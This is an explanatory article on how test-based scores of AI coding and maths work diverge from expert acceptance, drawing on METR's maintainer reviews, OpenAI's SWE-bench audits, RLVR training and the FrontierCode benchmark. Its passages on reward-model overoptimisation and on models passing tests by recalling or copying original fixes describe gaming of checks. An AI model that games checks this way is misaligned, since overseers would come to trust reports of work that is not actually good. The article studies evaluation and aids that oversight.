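# Automatic checks and expert judgement of AI work: how large the gap is and whether it closes with scale

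## Two ways of scoring the same piece of work

Algorithmic scoring and holistic evaluation are two ways of deciding whether an AI system has done a task well. In algorithmic scoring, a program grades the output without human judgement, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a final answer with a stored one. In holistic evaluation, an expert looks at the whole output and judges whether it is good enough to use as it stands. The two often give different results, because an output can pass the program's check without being good enough for the expert to accept. Most published scores of AI systems come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that usually rely on algorithmic scoring. Anyone who uses those scores to predict how much useful work a system can do therefore needs to know how large the difference is and whether it shrinks as the systems improve.

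### A pull request

Programmers propose changes to a shared code base through pull requests. A pull request bundles new code with its tests and documentation, and the project's maintainers either merge it or send it back. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes one that an AI agent wrote. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from Anthropic. The task came from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting grapheme clusters, the units that a reader sees as single characters. (A family emoji is one grapheme cluster, although the computer stores it as several symbols joined together.)

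The programmer who originally did this task also wrote 26 test cases for it. They check, for example, that the first three characters of "hello" come out as "hel", that an emoji comes out whole, and that negative positions count back from the end. The agent never saw these tests, and its function passed them. A reviewer then read the whole submission, looking for five possible failings, and found four. The agent had not written adequate tests of its own, the documentation was missing or below the project's standard, there were formatting problems, and the code was longer than necessary because it did not use a helper function already in the library and added redundant input checks. By the reviewer's standard the submission could not be merged as it was, and METR estimated that fixing it would take a person about 15 minutes.

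The tests could hardly have caught any of this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the usual design, which is that of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, plus regression tests, which passed before and must still pass. A submission counts as correct only if it passes every test. All of these tests check what the program does when it runs, not whether the next programmer will be able to read it.

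### An olympiad problem

Something similar happens in mathematics. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to find every strictly increasing function g from the real numbers onto the real numbers such that g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x for all x.

The model tried a straight line, g(x) = ax + b. Substituting this into the equation and matching coefficients gives a² = a + 20, so a is 5 or −4, and b must be 0. An increasing function needs a positive slope, which leaves g(x) = 5x. The model ended its solution by calling this the unique answer.

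The answer is right, but the problem is to find all such functions, and the attempt covers only straight lines without ruling out curves. The missing argument is fairly short. Setting x = 0 and then x = g(0) shows that g(0) = 0, so g and its inverse both send positive numbers to positive numbers. Applying g and its inverse repeatedly to a positive x therefore gives a sequence of positive numbers that extends in both directions. By the equation, each term equals the previous term plus 20 times the term before that, so the terms have the form A·5ⁿ + B·(−4)ⁿ. Going backwards, the second part shrinks more slowly than the first and changes sign at each step, so some terms would be negative unless B = 0. Hence g(x) = 5x for positive x, and the same reasoning covers negative x.

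An answer matcher, a program that compares the final answer with the stored one, accepts the attempt even though it lacks this argument. Luong and colleagues point out that a marker at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who awards up to seven points for the reasoning, would give it little or nothing.

The same correct answer can be written in many ways ("all real numbers except −4", or a union of two intervals), so Luong and colleagues had a language model compare the final answers and ignore the reasoning. It disagreed with human graders on nine of 800 solutions. Poor matching therefore explains little of the gap between the automatic check and an expert marker, who also judges the reasoning.

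A *false pass* is an output that passes the check although an expert would reject it. Both cases above are false passes. A *false fail* is an output that fails the check although an expert would accept it. OpenAI gives an example from a Python project where the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so the tests crash on valid solutions that call the function something else.

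### Why automatic checks dominate

Once someone has written a test suite, running it on the next model costs almost nothing and gives a quick result, whereas expert reading costs the same every time. OpenAI recommends more grading by trained reviewers but calls it "resource-intensive". In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview from autumn 2025, METR researcher David Rein says his organisation's tasks lean towards software partly because it is easier to check and partly because METR is concerned with particular risks. He says it is very hard to write code that verifies whether a summary or a piece of fiction is any good.

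Documentation is a similar case. A program can confirm that every function has a comment above it, but a test case can't easily capture whether the comment would help a newcomer, because that depends on what the prose means and what the newcomer already knows. A *hard-to-verify task* is one like this, where no easy and reliable automatic check covers what the users want.

The preference for checkable tasks also changes the tasks that remain. One olympiad problem had the answer "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". To make it easier to grade, Luong and colleagues asked instead how many such numbers lie between 2 and 2000, a question with the single answer 1009. They also rewrote a geometry problem that asked for a proof that an angle is 45°, so that it asked for a third of the angle's size. These changes make the grading dependable and the answers harder to guess, but the proof in the geometry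 problem is no longer graded.

### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

Developers also favour automatic checks in training, where the choice of check affects what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, the training program gives each of the model's outputs a numerical reward, then adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. A common version samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, making answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

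The reward has to come from somewhere. For ordinary conversation, developers have usually asked people which of two answers they prefer, and then trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. Its score stands in for the human verdict millions of times over. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF. The weakness is that the score only approximates what people think, and a model under enough pressure to raise it can end up with a higher score and worse answers, a failure known as *overoptimisation*. (A *model judge* is a close relative of the reward model: a general language model that someone asks to grade another model's output.)

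*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, removes the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, puts a verification function in its place. The function pays a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. In symbols, training looks for the model that maximises

E[v(y)] − β · KL(model ‖ reference),

where v(y) is the verifier's reward for output y, and the second term is a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the model that training started from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where this works: mathematics with a symbolic or formal checker, code with unit tests, formal logic, factual questions with a database, and games.

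It seems too optimistic to claim, as the same guide does, that RLVR can go wrong only when a model finds incorrect solutions that pass verification. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the opposite error as equally real, since a verifier that rejects correct answers trains the model away from them. The olympiad example shows a further problem, which arises even when the verifier makes no mistakes. A matcher gives g(x) = 5x the same reward with or without a proof, so the proof brings no advantage in training.

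METR hypothesizes from this that systems trained on checkable rewards may turn out better at checkable tasks than at others, so benchmarks made of checkable tasks would overstate how useful the systems are. Rein acknowledges this concern in the AXRP interview but is a little more relaxed about it. He thinks that if the training methods are general, developers may find it fairly easy to extend them to other kinds of work.

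### Three measures

Write C for the event that an output passes the automatic check, and H for the event that an expert would accept it as it stands. Three quantities then matter:

- The *pass rate*, P(C), is the share of all attempts that pass the check.
- The *acceptance rate*, P(H), is the share of all attempts that an expert would accept.
- *Acceptance among passing outputs*, P(H|C), is the share of the passing outputs that an expert would accept.

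The *gap* is P(C) − P(H), in percentage points. It equals the share of attempts that are false passes minus the share that are false fails, so the two errors can cancel. If 10% of attempts are false passes and 10% are false fails, the gap is zero even though the check is wrong on 20% of attempts.

If every output that an expert would accept also passes the check, there are no false fails and the three measures fit together simply:

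P(H) = P(C) × P(H|C).

That assumption is probably a fair approximation for code of this kind, but it needs checking elsewhere. METR (2026) had project maintainers review 31 patches, submitted for 27 problems, that had failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the 500 SWE-bench problems that passed a human screening. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one problem. OpenAI audited 138 problems from the same benchmark that o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. The two findings are compatible because a faulty test can reject a valid patch, but many patches that fail it are wrong anyway. Still, 27 problems is a small sample, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

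Experts also vary in what they accept. When METR mixed in human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them, so some of any measured gap between automatic checks and expert judgement is disagreement among experts.

Suppose one model passes the check on 40% of its attempts and has 20% accepted, while its successor passes on 80% and has 50% accepted.

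| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, P(C) | 40% | 80% |
| Acceptance rate, P(H) | 20% | 50% |
| Gap, P(C) − P(H) | 20 points | 30 points |
| Acceptance among passing outputs, P(H\|C) | 50% | 62.5% |

The gap has grown by half, from 20 to 30 percentage points, even though a passing output from the later model is more likely to be usable than one from the earlier model. The gap is the pass rate multiplied by the share of passing outputs that experts reject. That share fell from 50% to 37.5%, but the later model has twice as many passing outputs. Experts would have had to accept 75% of the later model's passing outputs for the gap to stay at 20 points.

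Which measure to use depends on what one wants to know. A programmer looking at a patch that has passed the checks needs P(H|C), and a manager estimating how much finished work to expect needs P(H). Someone correcting a benchmark score needs the gap in points. The choice matters little when the pass rate is close to 100%, because the gap is then about the share of outputs that experts reject.

### When every criterion must hold

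Expert acceptance is hard to earn partly because the work has to meet several criteria at once. METR's reviewers graded pull requests using a short *rubric*, a written list of criteria to grade one by one: core function, tests, documentation, formatting and general code quality. A pull request was ready to merge only if it failed none of them.

Suppose a model meets each of five such criteria 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would then meet all five on 33% of its attempts (0.8⁵). At 95% on each criterion, it would meet all five on 77% of attempts, and to reach 90% it would need about 98% on each.

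The 33% figure assumes that failures on different criteria are independent, which is a strong assumption. A model that meets each criterion 80% of the time would satisfy the whole list 80% of the time if its failures all fell on the same attempts, and might never satisfy it if they never coincided. Real failures presumably lie between these extremes, so the 33% is better read as an illustration than an estimate.

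A gap that widens from one model to the next does not by itself show that the unchecked qualities are falling behind. If the automatic check covers one of the five criteria and a model meets each criterion independently with probability p, the gap between the two scores is p − p⁵. As the model improves equally on all five, the gap widens until p reaches about 67%, where it is 53 points, then narrows to 47 points at p = 80% and 18 points at p = 95%. The share of passing outputs that are accepted, p⁴, rises throughout.

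### Four meanings of "scale"

Whether the gap closes "with scale" also depends on what "scale" means. In the loosest sense, it means *newer model generations*, with systems compared by release date. A new generation usually differs from the last in size, data, training method and tools, so a trend across generations can show whether the gap closed but not which change caused it.

*Training compute*, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is narrower. Measuring its effect requires varying it while keeping the method fixed, which few outsiders can do with the largest models. In the AXRP interview, Rein raises the possibility that AI systems have improved steadily only because the money and compute behind them have grown, and that progress might stop if the economy could no longer pay for that growth.

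*Test-time compute* is the computation a finished model uses while answering, through longer reasoning, more samples or rounds of revision. Luong and colleagues give a fairly clean comparison. In a single call, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 55.2% of the marks on their easier set of proof problems. Without retraining, the same model earned 69.5% inside a program that made it check and repair its own solution for up to 30 rounds, with 100 such runs in parallel. In practice, training and test-time compute are hard to separate, because large-scale RLVR itself encourages models to reason longer before answering, as *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) notes.

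Finally, the *size of the reward model or judge* is a property of the grader, and increasing it can narrow the gap with or without changing the outputs. Suppose experts accept 50% of a model's outputs, and a larger, stricter judge passes 60% of them where a smaller one passed 80%. The gap drops from 30 points to 10. If the larger judge passes everything the experts would accept, false passes have also become rarer, but the outputs are the same. If developers use the larger judge to choose among several outputs or to supply the rewards in training, the outputs that reach the expert also change, and the acceptance rate can change with them.

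## What reviewers find in code that passes its tests

The grapheme-cluster submission was one of 15 that METR's staff read for the August 2025 update, and none of the 15 was ready to merge. METR followed up in March 2026 with a larger study, in which maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches from five models. These two studies are the most direct measurements of the gap for code, but their samples are fairly small and the tests themselves have faults.

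### One agent, 15 submissions

For the August study, METR took 15 issues from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test data. It kept only issues for which the human author had written tests. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. These times came from an earlier randomised trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down.

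The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple program that let it search and edit files and run commands. It passed the human author's tests on 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points at 95% confidence. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the original human solution on GitHub. It then picked one attempt per issue at random, and its reviewers had time to review 15 of the 18. Four of these had passed the tests and 11 had failed. The table gives the share of submissions with each type of problem.

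| Failing found by the reviewer | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

(The 89% figure excludes two issues that needed no documentation.) Every submission had at least three of the five failings, and a fifth of them had all five.

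Only core functionality, which the tests check, differs much between the columns. The other failings were about as common among submissions that passed as among those that failed. If this pattern holds in larger samples, a model could become much better at passing tests while its documentation stayed just as poor. But with four submissions in the right-hand column, one different verdict would change an entry by 25 points.

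Some of the failings may come from the instructions. METR instructed the agent to test its work and run the project's linting steps (automatic style checks), but didn't mention code documentation. METR suggests that project-specific prompts with good examples could help close the gap. Missing instructions would not explain every failing, since about three-quarters of the submissions had formatting or similar problems despite the instruction on linting.

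Sometimes the correct behaviour isn't clear. One stdlib issue asked for a function that applies a given operation to each element of an array. The agent's version skipped empty positions and returned the array at the end, but the human's version did neither. None of the six test cases covers these differences. The reviewer couldn't tell from the issue which behaviour was right, so they accepted the core function, but they rejected the submission for its tests, documentation and formatting.

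The tests caught a real fault in the agent's patch for an issue in the Hypothesis library. Users of the library can register their own rule for generating data of a certain type, but the patch ignored that rule when the type had a second name, so two of the ten tests failed. A reviewer who only read the patch might well have missed the fault, because the patch was a few lines long and looked reasonable.

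None of the four passing submissions in the August study was acceptable, but four is a small sample. If experts would accept a share p of all passing submissions, the chance of seeing none accepted in four is (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 53%. The result is therefore consistent with experts accepting anywhere from none to about half of the model's passing work.

METR also cautions that stdlib and Hypothesis are mature projects with unusually high standards, and that many programmers care less about documentation and formatting. Its reviewers thought the passing submissions were close to mergeable, with an average repair time of 26 minutes.

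### Maintainers review five models

For the March 2026 study, METR replaced its own reviewers with four active maintainers, who decide on pull requests in their projects. It recruited them by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

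The patches came from benchmark runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Five models wrote them: the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 are presumably the failing patches that METR used to look for false fails. The tasks were much smaller than those in the August study, with human fixes that change about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier set, so the results of the two studies are not directly comparable.

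METR restored each project to its state at the time of the issue and uploaded the patches to a private copy on GitHub. Maintainers then accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would at work. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, although some may have guessed from the style or recognised an old human fix.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common failing among the passing submissions in August, and removed stray debugging files from the patches. But each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers also did not have the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, though they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader.

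Each maintainer reviewed several patches for the same issue from different models, and might have become stricter or more lenient with repetition. METR compared decisions from earlier and later rounds, holding the model and the issue fixed, and found no sign of either.

The pass rate was on average 34.9 points higher than the acceptance rate across the five models (standard error 2.2). METR's headline figure is lower, at 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), because METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were.

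### Adjusting for strict reviewers

METR adjusts each model's acceptance rate by dividing it by 0.68, because the maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 already merged human patches. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%, meaning that its patches were accepted half as often as the human ones. The pass rates need no adjustment, since every human patch passes its tests.

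The two versions of the gap are enough to recover the averages behind them. If C is the mean pass rate and H the mean acceptance rate, then

C − H = 34.9 and C − H/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives H ≈ 23% and C ≈ 58%. Maintainers thus accepted about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests. The share varied by model: LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts rejections at between half and two-thirds of passing patches.

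There is a good case for some adjustment, because a maintainer who rejects a third of the patches that the project once merged will presumably reject some good AI patches too. Most of the rejected human patches also seem to have been close to mergeable. Maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and rated about 85% of human patches at 80% or higher.

It is less clear whether dividing by 0.68 is the right adjustment. If maintainers also accept some poor patches by mistake, the division overstates the models' performance. METR's standard errors also leave out the uncertainty in the 68% itself. With 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points, still well above zero.

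METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. This reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points. In rough numbers, 58 of every 100 attempts passed the tests. Maintainers accepted 23 of these and thought another 11 were close to mergeable, while the remaining 24 needed more work than that. So reviewers' fussiness over final details explains perhaps a third of the gap.

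### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch: it did not solve the issue properly (core functionality), it broke other code, or it fell short on code quality, for example by being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. METR reports that the mix of reasons changed from model to model.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had more patches accepted, but maintainers found core faults in more of its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 improved little on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate. On many issues where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote patches that passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

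Among the Anthropic models, then, the typical failure moved from code that doesn't work towards code that works but isn't written to the project's standards. A patch can improve in this way and still be unacceptable, and neither the pass rate nor the acceptance rate fully measures the improvement.

The reasons for rejection also differ in whether better tests would catch them. If a passing patch has a core fault, the tests were incomplete, and someone could write a better one. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul told LeadDev that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and that where they did, there may not have been enough tests. He regards code style as largely a matter of the maintainer's opinion. That is probably too dismissive, because the next contributor has to work within the project's conventions, but more tests would not settle questions of style.

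METR thinks that better prompting and some human feedback could well resolve many of the quality problems, so it does not take the rejections as proof that the models can't write mergeable code. The study measures how often an agent's first attempt is good enough without special preparation for these maintainers' standards.

### Does the gap widen with newer models?

METR fitted straight lines to the models' scores against their release dates. On the adjusted figures, the pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5, so a 95% interval runs from about −1 to +20. The estimate also changes a lot with the choice of models and projects, as the table shows (standard errors in brackets).

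| Patches included | Average gap, points | Change in gap, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | +15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |

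The row for leading models includes only those that had the top score when they were released. This excludes GPT-5 and leaves four Claude models. The trend then falls by more than half, to a third of its standard error. A finding that depends this much on one model is weak, as METR says. The standard errors are also too small because they account for the limited number of patches but not for the possibility that a different five models would have shown a different trend.

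In scikit-learn the gap narrowed, though by little more than the standard error of the change. The contrast with Sphinx and pytest is hard to interpret because those projects had one maintainer each, so the difference could just as well be due to the maintainers as to the projects.

Even if the gap really were widening, passing patches would not necessarily be getting worse. If experts always accept half of passing patches, the gap grows from 20 to 35 points when the pass rate rises from 40% to 70%.

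METR's data fit this pattern rather well. Combining the adjusted and unadjusted trends in the same way as the two averages above implies that the pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the unadjusted acceptance rate by about 12.5. Maintainers would thus have accepted about 45 of each extra 100 patches that passed, compared with 40 in every 100 on average. If they had accepted 40% of passing patches throughout, the unadjusted gap would have widened by about 17 points a year, slightly more than the 15.5 that METR observed. The rise in pass rates is therefore enough to explain all of the widening.

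An appendix to the study gives each model's acceptance rate among passing patches, but the samples are too small to show whether this rate has changed. Reviewers judged between 30 patches (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 63 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) per model, so each rate has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 18 points either way.

The widening also has a limit, because pass rates can't exceed 100%. Once they stop rising, the gap can change only if experts accept a different share of the passing work.

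METR repeated the comparison using *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long they would take a person.

| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
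| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The drop from 50 minutes to eight looks more dramatic than a gap in percentage points, mainly because of how the measure works. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are fairly similar in length, and success falls only slowly as they get longer. A moderate drop in the success rate therefore greatly shortens the task length at which half of attempts succeed, sometimes moving it beyond the range of the data. METR trusts the finding that tests overstate the horizon by a large amount, but not the trend. Its confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to +2 months.

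### Has the acceptance rate risen at all?

Entropic Thoughts' March 2026 blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much bleaker conclusion from the same data, arguing that merge rates show no improvement since early 2025. The post compares three descriptions of the five merge rates: a gently rising line, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and a constant. It leaves out each model in turn, fits each description to the other four and tests how well it predicts the missing rate. The mean squared error is 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the constant, so the constant predicts best.

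This is too little evidence for the post's claim that language models have not improved at programming for over a year. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 11 percentage points for the line and 10 for the constant, which is hardly a difference. The method also puts a rising line at a disadvantage here, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model in the sample. When it is left out, the line has to be extrapolated back from four models released within about seven months of each other, so small errors in the slope become large errors in the prediction.

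METR's averages point to a real rise in merge rates over the whole period. If each rate is a share of 95 independent patches, the yearly increase of 12.5 points has a standard error of about four points, so chance alone would rarely produce an increase that large.

The narrower claim that merge rates have been flat since early 2025 is harder to dismiss, but the data are also compatible with slow progress. The pass rate on these issues rose from about 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If maintainers kept accepting 40% of passing patches, the acceptance rate would have risen by only about five points, which is too little to detect in samples of this size.

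Readers on the forum LessWrong, where *Are LLMs not getting better?* also appeared, objected to the choice of models. One pointed out that the series mixes flagship models with Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet line and stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many programmers noticed a jump in quality. Entropic Thoughts had already addressed part of this in a postscript, saying that people had reported such jumps throughout 2025 too, and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model newer than Sonnet 4.5.

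### Valid patches that fail the tests

In all its main estimates, METR assumes that a maintainer would reject any patch that fails the tests. In its own check, METR found a false fail on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI, by contrast, found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but the two samples are very different.

OpenAI looked at 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. A model keeps failing problems with faulty tests however good its patch is, so a group selected this way will contain more of them. The 59.4% is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's 27 issues came from only three projects, and the 31 patches were left over from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample.

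The most common fault in OpenAI's audit, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution, such as using the function name `get_annotation`. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. One such problem comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The original pull request fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description mentions only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

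Correcting for these faults would shrink METR's gap but not remove it. Suppose, generously, that a model failed all 82 faulty problems only because of the tests, and that maintainers would accept 40% of those patches, the same share as for patches that pass. Its acceptance rate would rise by about 6.5 points, and the average gap would fall from 35 points to about 28 before adjustment and from 24 to about 15 after it.

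The problem is more serious for the trend. A stronger model writes valid fixes for more of the faulty problems, so it has more false fails, and they make up a larger share of its failures. If 16% of problems have unfair tests, those can account for at most a third of the failures of a model that passes half the time, but up to four-fifths of the failures of a model that passes 80% of the time. METR had too few patches to estimate a separate rate for each model, so it applied the same rate to the failures of all five. This gives the weakest model the largest correction, when the strongest probably needs it. If the correction grew with ability, the gap would widen more slowly than METR estimated.

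Familiarity with the answers, by contrast, raises pass rates. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or details of the task text from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, a web framework. Such a pass is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new issue. It is unclear how this affects the gap, since a maintainer might well accept a patch that closely follows the human one.

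OpenAI responded to these problems by recommending another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Software agents under human supervision then judged 200 of the 731 to be broken. A separate team of engineers, five of whom reviewed each task, judged 249 to be broken.

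The audit found both false fails and false passes. False fails arose because some tests were too strict and some prompts left out things that the tests demand. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers gave low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. These passes are false even if the only standard is whether the code works. False passes can also come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

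Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Almost a third of the tasks have faults, so some of that rise may reflect better guesses about what the tests require. A high pass rate on this benchmark is therefore a poor starting point for measuring the gap between automatic checks and expert judgement, unless someone also reads the patches.

### Models released in 2026

No one seems to have repeated METR's blinded review with models from 2026. The closest substitute is a benchmark with grading criteria meant to capture maintainers' judgement in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), who work with Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describe its 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

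A maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, which would stop a merge, or as a lesser sign of quality. A patch passes only if it clears every blocker, and its score is then the weighted share of criteria it meets. Otherwise it scores zero. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and language models judge matters such as readability.

Two of the checks address weaknesses that METR and OpenAI found. The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail if they are useful. A language model also adapts the reference tests to the names and wording the agent chose, so that a valid solution doesn't fail over a function name.

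One task asked for a single function through which a program would print all its warnings. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had classed this fault as one that blocks merging, so the patch failed. A test of the program's current behaviour could not have found the fault. The judgement is a fine one, because another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a correction afterwards.

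Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results when the benchmark came out in June 2026, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

Because the three sets are nested, their averages imply that Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and about 55% on the middle 50. These figures are approximate because the average for each set uses the model's best reasoning setting. Scores can't exceed pass rates, so on the easiest third of the tasks the model usually met every requirement that the maintainer considered essential. That looks much better than the patches in METR's study, although the tasks differ and no maintainer read the individual patches in FrontierCode.

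FrontierCode can't show whether the gap has narrowed, because Lu and colleagues don't give a separate pass rate for the behavioural tests. They report 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, but Cognition was assessing its own product and keeps the tasks private. The benchmark has also changed quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a zero to runs that looked up the solution online, and version 2.0 has since replaced it on Cognition's leaderboard.

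### Merge rates in everyday use

Projects merge agents' pull requests far more often than METR's figures would suggest. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub and found that projects had merged about 71% of them, compared with the 23% of attempts that METR's maintainers accepted. The merge rate was 83% for OpenAI's Codex, 65% for Cursor, 59% for Claude Code, 54% for Devin and 43% for GitHub's Copilot.

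Much of the difference comes from what a merge means in the two settings. METR asked whether a first attempt met a large project's standards without revision. On GitHub, a person may have revised the work before it was merged, or nobody may have looked at it closely. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how agents fix performance problems, cites evidence for both. In one earlier study, projects merged most pull requests from Claude Code, but nearly half only after human revision. In another, most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. Standards also vary. One of the LessWrong commenters merges everything automatically in a one-person project and deals with problems later because this is faster.

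Who submits a pull request also affects whether it is merged. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, which predates coding agents. A contributor's earlier dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of a merge more than including tests did. In a 2021 study, projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people. METR's maintainers did not know who had written a patch, which removes most of this influence. It still affects merge rates on GitHub, so the differences between Codex and Copilot may be due as much to who uses them, and where, as to the quality of the code.

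## The cost of finishing an answer that already passes

An agent's pull request that no maintainer would merge as it stands can still save a programmer time if finishing it is quicker than doing the whole task by hand. The gap between pass rate and acceptance rate can't show whether finishing it is quicker, because a submission that lacks one comment counts the same as one that needs rewriting.

### Repair times

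In its August 2025 study, METR estimated how long a person would need to make each of the 15 reviewed submissions mergeable. The average was 42 minutes over all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. The original developers spent an average of 78 minutes per task, so finishing a passing submission would take about a third as long as doing the task by hand.

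METR describes these estimates as very rough and subjective. Its reviewers, not the code's original authors, made them by comparing each submission with the finished human version. A programmer without that version would first have to find out what was wrong.

Test results also only loosely predicted repair time. METR estimated that it would take 20 minutes to fix the Hypothesis patch that had failed two tests, but 30 minutes to fix the stdlib array function, whose core code the reviewer had accepted.

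### When delegation saves time

Suppose a programmer gives a task to an agent. Let T be the time the task would take by hand, v the time to instruct the agent and review its output, p the pass rate, and f the time to repair an output that passes. If the attempt fails, the programmer throws it away and does the task by hand. The expected time with the agent is then

v + p·f + (1 − p)·T,

which is less than T when

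v < p(T − f).

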